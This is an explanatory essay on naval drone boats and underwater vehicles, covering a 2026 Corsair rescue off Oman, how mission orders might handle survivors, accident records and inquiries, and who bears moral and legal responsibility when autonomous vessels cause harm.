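A USV helped rescue two people after their US Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman in June 2026. Marine Link's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) puts the crash at about 3 a.m. local time on 9 June. ABC News reports that the USV, a Corsair, located the aviators, who boarded it. It then carried them to another place on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard.

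According to CENTCOM's statement, reprinted in Seapower's *U.S. Army Crew Safely Rescued After Helicopter Lost at Sea* (2026), the rescue took about two hours and both aviators were in stable condition. The Corsair belonged to the navy's Task Force 59, one of several units involved. CENTCOM credits its naval command and the 82nd Airborne Division with leading the effort. US officials described the rescue as the first successful one at sea by an unmanned surface vessel.

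Al-Monitor's *Drone rescue highlights US Navy's autonomous push* (2026) reports that an operator was "piloting from afar" when a Corsair drone boat rescued US military pilots after a crash near Oman. The headline of DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) suggests instead that the boat acted by itself. Crimes.bg's *С какъв дрон САЩ спасиха пилотите на сваления хеликоптер AH-64 Apache?*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters, places the operator at a Task Force 59 command post and says the military chose the Corsair because it could reach the aviators fastest.

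People therefore decided to attempt the rescue, chose the boat and controlled it remotely. It is unclear from public accounts whether the boat navigated part of the way by itself and whether the operator or the software first recognized the aviators. The rescue is good evidence that a small USV with a working link can recover people at night, but very little evidence that a vehicle out of contact would notice survivors or respond properly to them.

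The rescue was also fairly easy once the boat arrived, because the aviators could climb aboard. An unconscious person couldn't, and people in very cold water can lose the use of their hands within minutes. Stars and Stripes (2026) points out that robots are of limited value to badly injured people if there are no medics, and that some rescues need substantial forces to protect the people being recovered. Earlier in 2026, recovering the two-person crew of a US fighter shot down over Iran took dozens of aircraft and hundreds of personnel.

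Sparrow and Lucas thought in 2016 that even large autonomous vessels would probably be unable to take prisoners aboard. The 24-foot Corsair can at least carry cooperative passengers. Its 1,000-pound payload allows for about five people at 200 pounds each, if it carries nothing else. Enemy sailors might try to damage or seize the boat, and nobody would be aboard to treat or guard them. Giving them a raft and a beacon instead would avoid those problems.

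Corsairs also carried out the one-way attack on Bandar Abbas five weeks later, though Janes describes those boats as a military variant. A boat full of explosives has little room for survivors and would endanger them, but its commander could still have it report them on the way to its target. The help a commander should have a vehicle give to people in the water therefore depends on its load and task as well as its design.

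### Survivors on a covert mission

Suppose a UUV on silent patrol off a hostile coast raises a camera and detects six people in the water. It can't determine their nationality. Its orders contain the goals and constraints of the search-and-sample mission but no instructions about survivors.

Under the NPS method, the UUV would continue its search, because finding people in the water doesn't violate any of its constraints. If the people were in a raft, it might turn away, since its orders require it to stay 1,000 metres from surface contacts. A rule that let it depart from its orders only to act more cautiously wouldn't help either, because to help them it would have to move closer and take a greater risk.

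A commander could settle the case in advance with a constraint and two added goals:

The vehicle must not leave people in the water or in a raft without trying to mark their position. If it detects people within 2 nautical miles and a closer look confirms them, it stops its current goal and starts the rescue goal. It approaches to 200 metres and releases a raft and a distress beacon. The limit on distance from surface contacts does not apply to the survivors. When the rescue goal succeeds, fails or ends because of a constraint, the vehicle starts the withdrawal goal, in which it moves 5 nautical miles away, reports the survivors' position and returns to base.

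The beacon would alert whoever was nearest, including the enemy, which is right if the aim is to save lives. But it would also reveal that someone had been there. A timer could delay the signal to give the UUV time to get away. At 5 knots, the enemy would have to search about 20 square nautical miles after a 30-minute delay and about 314 after two hours. People in cold water may not survive two hours. A short delay would be reasonable in cold water, and a longer one in a warm sea, where the raft alone might keep people alive.

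The UUV should not delay if its own attack put the people in the water. The enemy already knows from the explosion that an attacker is nearby, so a beacon reveals little more.

The constraint also makes the orders longer. Detecting people adds a fourth outcome to each of the original five goals, and the two new goals have three outcomes each, which raises the number of next steps from 15 to 26. If the UUV could resume whichever goal it had interrupted, the writer would need to specify at least 50 next steps, because the orders have no memory and can't loop. Sending it home is simpler, and the area is no longer a good place to hide.

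Each false alarm would end the patrol. If the software mistook seals or debris for people once every ten days on average, only about 5 per cent of 30-day patrols would finish. For 90 per cent to finish, such mistakes would have to average no more than about one every 285 days. An enemy could also float heated dummies to draw UUVs out of hiding.

A commander who finds these drawbacks too great could have the UUV drop a raft without a beacon, or report the survivors only when its silent period ends. People might die as a result of either choice, and the commander would have to sign off on it before launch. The same constraint would have far smaller drawbacks on a USV that patrols openly and keeps a radio link, because the vehicle could report at once and stand by while its supervisor checked whether the people were real.

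## Investigating failures and deciding who answers for them

A commander who orders a UUV to leave survivors without a beacon may later have to defend that decision, and the people who built the vehicle, loaded its software and watched its reports may have to defend their own. Before anyone can fairly blame them, investigators have to establish what the vehicle did and why, sometimes without having the vehicle to examine.

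### The records an inquiry needs

Suppose a USV on patrol hits a fishing boat. Its sensors may have missed the boat, its software may have miscalculated the boat's course, or its rudder may have jammed during a correct turn. Investigators need several kinds of record to tell these causes apart.

| Record | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Approved orders, with the officer's signature | Whether the vehicle ran what the officer approved |
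| Software version and settings | Whether anyone changed the vehicle's behaviour after its last tests |
| Raw sensor data | Whether the boat was detectable |
| List of contacts | Whether the software found the boat, and how it classified it |
| Outcomes and constraint warnings | Why the mission moved from one goal to the next |
| Engine and rudder commands, with measured responses | Whether the hardware worked |
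| Messages and a copy of the operator's screen | What people knew, and when |

A navy has to keep the raw sensor data because the list of contacts omits any boat that the software missed. It also needs accurate clocks. If the clock on a USV travelling at 25 knots is wrong by 5 seconds, investigators will place the USV about 64 metres from its true position.

DoD's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2026), a US defence manual on testing autonomous systems, lists among its methods "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what the decision software is doing as well as how the vehicle moves. With MOOS-IvP, for example, the log could include every behaviour's ratings and weights, so an investigator could see that the search had outweighed collision avoidance. The same kind of log from a neural network would contain numbers that nobody can interpret, but investigators could still change the network's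 inputs one at a time to see which change would have prevented the collision.

### Saving the log when the vehicle sinks

When a vehicle sinks in deep water, its log is usually lost too. After the British research submersible Autosub2 was lost beneath an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005, the inquiry had no vehicle to examine and could not establish a definite cause. One-way attack boats also destroy their logs, even on successful missions.

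A submerged vehicle can't send its whole log by acoustic modem. If its sonar records one megabyte a second for 20 hours, it produces 72 gigabytes, which would take more than 180 years to send at 100 bits a second. But a 50-byte message giving the vehicle's goal, outcome and position would take 4 seconds. Investigators could use a few such messages to work out which branch of the orders the vehicle had taken before it disappeared.

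A vehicle that has to stay silent could carry a recording capsule that floats free if the vehicle sinks, like those on newer merchant ships. On a covert mission, the capsule might lead an enemy to the wreck, so it would need encryption and perhaps a delay before it transmits. A USV with a good radio link can send its sensor data and commands ashore until impact. A navy should require this for one-way attacks, since nobody will recover the boat.

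The navy that holds the log may also have a motive to alter it, because the contents could be embarrassing. At each contact, the vehicle could send an independent office a digital fingerprint of the log, which would expose any later change, as the signature does for the orders. A 32-byte fingerprint takes less than 3 seconds to send at 100 bits a second. The fingerprint can't reveal data that the vehicle never recorded.

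### The NPS data strategy

In *Data Strategy for Autonomous Systems*, NPS researchers Brutzman, Blais and Norbraten (2023) call the collection and analysis of data from robot experiments "haphazard and incomplete". They want a common way to archive mission orders, telemetry and sensor data so that people can play them back.

Manufacturers store data in different formats, and an investigator may be unable to read a log without the maker's own software. The researchers propose using the Data Format Description Language, a standard way to describe a file's layout so that general-purpose software can read it. If two firms' boats collided, investigators could then put both logs on one timeline without relying on either firm to interpret its own.

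In a 2021 summary, Brutzman and colleagues argue that without such a strategy, all experiments, real or virtual, are unrepeatable. Keeping the orders with the sensor data lets a team run the same software on the same inputs and check whether it makes the same choice. The team can then correct the software and test it again.

When investigators replay a collision with corrected software, the recorded sensor data stops matching the vehicle's path once the software turns the vehicle away. They then need a simulator to estimate what the sensors would have detected, and their conclusion depends on the simulator's accuracy.

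### Two accidents off California

The US Navy's drone-boat tests in 2025 show how hard it is to assign responsibility without public records. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China, is reportedly encountering multiple obstacles* carries an investigation by Jeans for Reuters, which reports that a boat stalled in July during a test involving craft from two rival firms, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another drone boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed.

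An accident a few weeks earlier put people in more danger. A support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. This account is plausible, but it comes from a single anonymous source, and the navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. The pause was a sensible precaution but does not establish that L3Harris was at fault, and the company said it stood behind its product's safety.

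Two programs can each work as designed and still fail together. Suppose the outside program stops sending commands when it crashes, because its programmers expect the boat to stop. The boat's own controller, however, keeps the boat at its last speed when commands stop arriving. Each program could pass its own tests, but the mismatch could cause an accident if someone then attached a towline without confirming that the engine was off.

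People also need a simple rule for the first few seconds after something goes wrong. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) gives the speed of BlackSea's GARC boat as 22 knots, or about 340 metres in 30 seconds. If a team spends those seconds working out why one boat has stalled, another may reach it. A standing order to stop every boat when one stalls would let the team investigate afterwards.

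In July 2026, a GARC took part in the navy's first live-fire exercise with that type of boat, and three Saronic Corsairs attacked Bandar Abbas. The navy had evidently regained enough confidence to use both firms' boats, but outsiders can't tell from this what it had corrected.

### An official inquiry on Lake Erie

A collision between a civilian USV and a motorboat produced much clearer findings. On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots on Lake Erie ran into a research USV operated by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The motorboat's operator suffered minor injuries.

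The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, only about a foot of the USV's hull was above water, in 3-foot waves. The motorboat had its radar and its receiver for other vessels' position signals switched off, which the rules allowed for a boat of its size. The NTSB concluded that the motorboat's operator could not easily detect the USV and so could not act to avoid it.

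The USV's pilot was working from home with the vehicle's navigational cameras and video recording off, which left the pilot without a view of approaching traffic and investigators without video evidence. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) reports that the pilot was passively monitoring the USV while it was in a mode that returned it to preset points if it drifted more than 150 feet. The NTSB found this monitoring insufficient in an area recreational boats often used.

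In October 2026, the NTSB recommended that the manufacturer make the USV easier to notice, that NOAA match its monitoring to the vehicle's actual level of autonomy, and that the Coast Guard write national standards. These recommendations are a better response than blaming the pilot alone, because a more attentive pilot would not have made the hull easier to see.

An American court dealt with another unattended vessel in 1947. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to omit a precaution if

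*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the loss. The Lake Erie collision destroyed a $186,000 USV and did about $100,000 of damage to the motorboat. If active monitoring had cost $300 for the evening, it would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a collision by at least 1 in 953. Counting the risk to life would strengthen the case for it. The formula is a good guide to ordinary collisions, although an owner who has kept no records of near misses will have little idea of *P*.

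### Who could have prevented the towing accident

Several people could have prevented the towing accident off California. The public accounts don't show which precautions they took, but the table lists reasonable ones for each role.

| Person | What they could have foreseen | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Crews will sometimes tow a boat with its power on | Fitted a switch that physically disconnects the engine |
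| Programmer | Commands may arrive late or not at all | Made the boat cut its thrust when commands stop |
| Maintainer | An update may not work with the outside control program | Checked the versions together and locked the engine before towing |
| Operator | The control program may still be able to start the engine | Confirmed that it had released control |
| Commander | An experimental boat may move unexpectedly near people | Banned towing with a live engine and allowed time to follow the rule |

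Any one of these precautions might have been enough. Blame therefore doesn't divide neatly into shares that add up to 100 per cent, and one person's failure doesn't excuse another's.

A first accident also changes what people can foresee. Once a boat had accelerated under tow, whoever authorized the next test had good reason to expect more trouble with commands. If a manufacturer knew about the fault and concealed it, the commander would have much less to answer for. The software version and test results matter as much as the sensor data because they help establish what each person knew.

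### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The towing accident has too many possible culprits. Robert Sparrow, the philosopher who later wrote about naval vehicles with Lucas, worried about the opposite problem. In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, he argued that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could kill someone without anybody being responsible. His argument is roughly:

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
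2. A fully autonomous weapon makes choices that its designers and commanders cannot fully predict or control.
3. Its designers are not responsible for a choice they did not make, especially if they warned that it might attack the wrong target.
4. Its commander is not responsible either, because the orders did not determine that choice.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
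6. Nobody is therefore responsible for the deaths it causes, so using it is wrong.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon with a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control fully but is too young to bear full responsibility.

The argument doesn't apply to every vehicle that operates alone. In the search-and-sample mission, people chose the next step for every outcome. If a bad branch sends the vehicle to the wrong area, investigators can find who wrote and approved that branch. The argument is more convincing for a weapon whose learned software selects a target for reasons nobody can reconstruct.

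Being unable to predict a machine's particular choice doesn't always excuse the person who made that choice possible. Someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is still responsible for releasing it. Sparrow considers a similar argument, that an officer accepts the risk of error when using any weapon, such as artillery that sometimes misses. He thinks it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible as the machine's choices depend less on its orders.

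Sparrow is right that there may be nobody to blame when a navy tests a weapon thoroughly and uses it cautiously, but it still makes a freak error. But the same can happen with a defective shell, and few people conclude that using shells is always wrong. Sparrow would answer that a shell doesn't choose its target. That difference may make autonomous killing objectionable for other reasons, but it doesn't explain why someone must be to blame for every death. A more plausible requirement is that someone answer for the decision to use the weapon, and a navy can meet it.

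### The NPS reply and unforeseen actions

The NPS researchers argue that whoever deploys the vehicle answers for it. In a January 2017 draft, they write that robots do what programmers and operators tell them to do, which may not be what those people meant. Since a robot is an object, it can't take over anyone's moral responsibility, which stays with the commander who has authority over the robot.

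They compare this with vicarious liability, the legal rule that makes an employer pay for harm an employee causes at work. They also accept that a manufacturer or programmer may be responsible for a flawed design if the operator's trust in the vehicle was misplaced.

The draft bases liability on whether people could reasonably foresee an outcome, but it also holds anyone who deploys a potentially lethal system liable for its later actions "even if unforeseen". These rules can be consistent, because a commander may fail to foresee something that a careful officer would have expected. If an armed USV attacks a fishing boat drifting with its engine off, the commander can't escape blame by saying they never thought of that possibility.

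The two statements conflict when no reasonable person could have foreseen the event. Suppose a supplier secretly installs a faulty chip that passes every test and later makes a vehicle open fire. The commander is liable under the rule for deployers but not under the foreseeability condition. The researchers' comparison with employers doesn't resolve this, because vicarious liability mainly decides who pays and doesn't show that the payer did anything wrong.

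The size of a fleet matters too. If each mission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious hidden fault, a commander who sends one vehicle can reasonably expect no trouble. But over 300 independent missions, the chance of at least one such fault is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26 per cent

The navy can foresee that some commander will probably be unlucky eventually, but not which one. It should therefore plan to compensate victims without treating that commander as a wrongdoer.

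The abstract of the published version, *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018), emphasizes simulation, testing and certification as the basis for human authority and trust. It neither repeats nor withdraws the rule about unforeseen actions. The emphasis on testing fits the foreseeability condition better, since tests are useful partly because they give commanders a sound basis for predicting what a vehicle will do.

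### Blame, guilt, command and the state

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "responsible" to mean several different things. Suppose a technician installs an untested update that makes a USV classify boats as hostile on weaker evidence, and nobody tells the commander. The USV, which has permission to attack a class of targets, then kills four people on a fishing boat.

| Kind of responsibility | What it depends on | Likely result |
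|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | What a person knew, controlled and could have done | The technician, and anyone who left no time for tests |
| Criminal guilt | An offence and the state of mind it requires | Perhaps neglect of duty, but probably no war crime |
| Command responsibility in law | A subordinate's crime that the commander should have prevented or punished | Probably does not apply |
| State liability | A breach of the state's legal obligations | The state owes compensation if the attack was unlawful |

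A war-crimes court would usually need proof of intent or knowledge, and carelessness with an update is unlikely to be enough. If the technician had deliberately made the USV attack civilians and the commander had known, both could be guilty. The NPS researchers use "command responsibility" in a broader sense, in which the commander may have to explain the deaths to the navy and lose the command without being guilty of anything.

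State liability fills part of Sparrow's responsibility gap because it doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can pay compensation even when it denies breaking the law. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the navy punished no one aboard. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without admitting legal liability. The payment helped the families, but many people wouldn't consider it justice for the deaths.

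Victims could also sue the user or manufacturer. Human Rights Watch (2015) considers holding commanders or programmers liable for negligence when a robot's unlawful acts were foreseeable. It accepts that such civil liability could compensate victims and deter some carelessness, but objects that it carries less social condemnation than a criminal conviction and that most victims would find it difficult to sue.

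American law gives military suppliers an additional defence. In 1988, the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not get out through the escape hatch. It ruled that a supplier is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A navy that approves a vehicle's design may protect its manufacturer from a lawsuit, so the navy takes on more of the duty to test the design.

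According to the Future of Life Institute, the legal and ethical scholar Peter Asaro warns that states may blame a system's malfunction instead of taking responsibility for their decisions. A malfunction may excuse an officer who could not have known about it, but it is a much weaker excuse for the state, which decided how much testing to fund and where to send the vehicle.

### Advance control directives

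A written record made before deployment could make these disputes easier to settle. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the document in which a patient specifies future medical treatment. It would cover periods when people can't intervene, because a vehicle is out of contact or acts too fast. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content:

- a description of the vehicle, including its vulnerabilities
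- the terrain, weather and other conditions it can operate in
- the missions the directive authorizes, with their limits
- the legal obligations and governance rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for functions the manufacturer designed and for behaviour the commander authorized
- safety procedures
- plans for a damaged vehicle and its recovery
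- what the vehicle will record for a later review.

The directive would cover more than mission orders do. Orders might require a UUV to stay out of a reef, while the directive would also record how accurately the vehicle can navigate and who accepted the risk of an error.

The commander would prepare and sign the directive after working through possible missions with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. The team would speed up the simulation for a slow vehicle, so that a 30-day patrol could fit into two hours, with pauses for important decisions. They would slow it down for a fast weapon so that people could examine each choice.

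Devitt bases moral responsibility on whether the commander was free to decide, knew the relevant facts and could act on them. A commander who was pressured into signing, or who signed because a bad test result was withheld, would not be fully responsible. This is a strength of the proposal, because investigators would have to check for a signature and also ask what the commander knew and whether refusal was a real option.

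Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change in ways that patients and doctors did not plan for. War is at least as unpredictable, so directives for machines may fail for the same reason. Devitt replies that people can limit a machine to a smaller set of functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. This reply is good for a survey in familiar water, but weaker for a UUV hunting an enemy who is trying to create situations that its directive doesn't cover.

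Devitt also expects senior leaders to work from a summary of the important decisions and limits, while the highest commander accepts ultimate responsibility. A summary might omit the condition that later causes an attack. The senior commander can fairly answer for choosing competent subordinates and giving them enough time, but deserves less blame for a technical detail that those subordinates hid or overlooked.

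To test whether the signer understands the vehicle, a navy could ask the signer to predict what it would do in situations that were not in the training, then compare the answers with a simulation. An officer who would be wrong in one situation out of ten still has a 12 per cent chance of getting 20 independent questions right, but only about a 1.5 per cent chance of getting 40 right. The test should concentrate on rare and dangerous situations, since an officer could do well on 40 ordinary ones and still misunderstand when the vehicle may fire.

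Without such a test, the directive could become a way of collecting signatures from people who will take the blame. Devitt borrows Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone who has little real control but absorbs the blame for a failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. This protects the organisation or manufacturer that caused the failure.

### What operators are owed

Blaming operators for poor design is already a problem on crewed ships. In August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The crew thought they had lost steering, but they had accidentally transferred it to another console. The captain later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The NTSB attributed the collision to poor navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the design of the touchscreen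 controls contributed. It was fair to hold the captain responsible for his own duties, but punishing him could not fix the controls.

Operators of unmanned vehicles should therefore train on the software they will use, and the training should include the failures they will have to recognize. Brutzman and colleagues recommend a qualification process for vehicles. A navy also needs one for operators, and should repeat the relevant parts after a major update. It should be cautious about what it infers from a pass, because DoD acknowledges that its models and measures for people working with autonomous systems are neither comprehensive nor mature.

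Operators also need authority to refuse a launch. Good reasons would include a software version that doesn't match the approved one, a disabled recorder, an untested response to lost contact, or more vehicles than one person can supervise. A senior officer may have grounds to launch anyway in an emergency, but should have to record the objection and sign for the decision, so that responsibility moves to that officer. Operators are unlikely to use this authority if refusing a launch damages their careers.

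After an accident, a navy should keep the inquiry into causes separate from any disciplinary case. People are more likely to admit that they misread a screen if their statement won't be used to punish them. American law similarly bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports in civil suits for damages. Disciplinary investigators can still collect their own evidence, including the vehicle's log.

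Investigators can ask other qualified operators to judge the same request with the same screen, workload and deadline, without telling them the outcome. If seven out of ten approve the same bad request, the navy should first correct the training or design. If nine out of ten refuse it, the original operator has more to explain. This comparison protects people from blame for mistakes the system made likely, but it shouldn't excuse someone who switched off a recorder to hide their actions or knowingly approved an attack on civilians.
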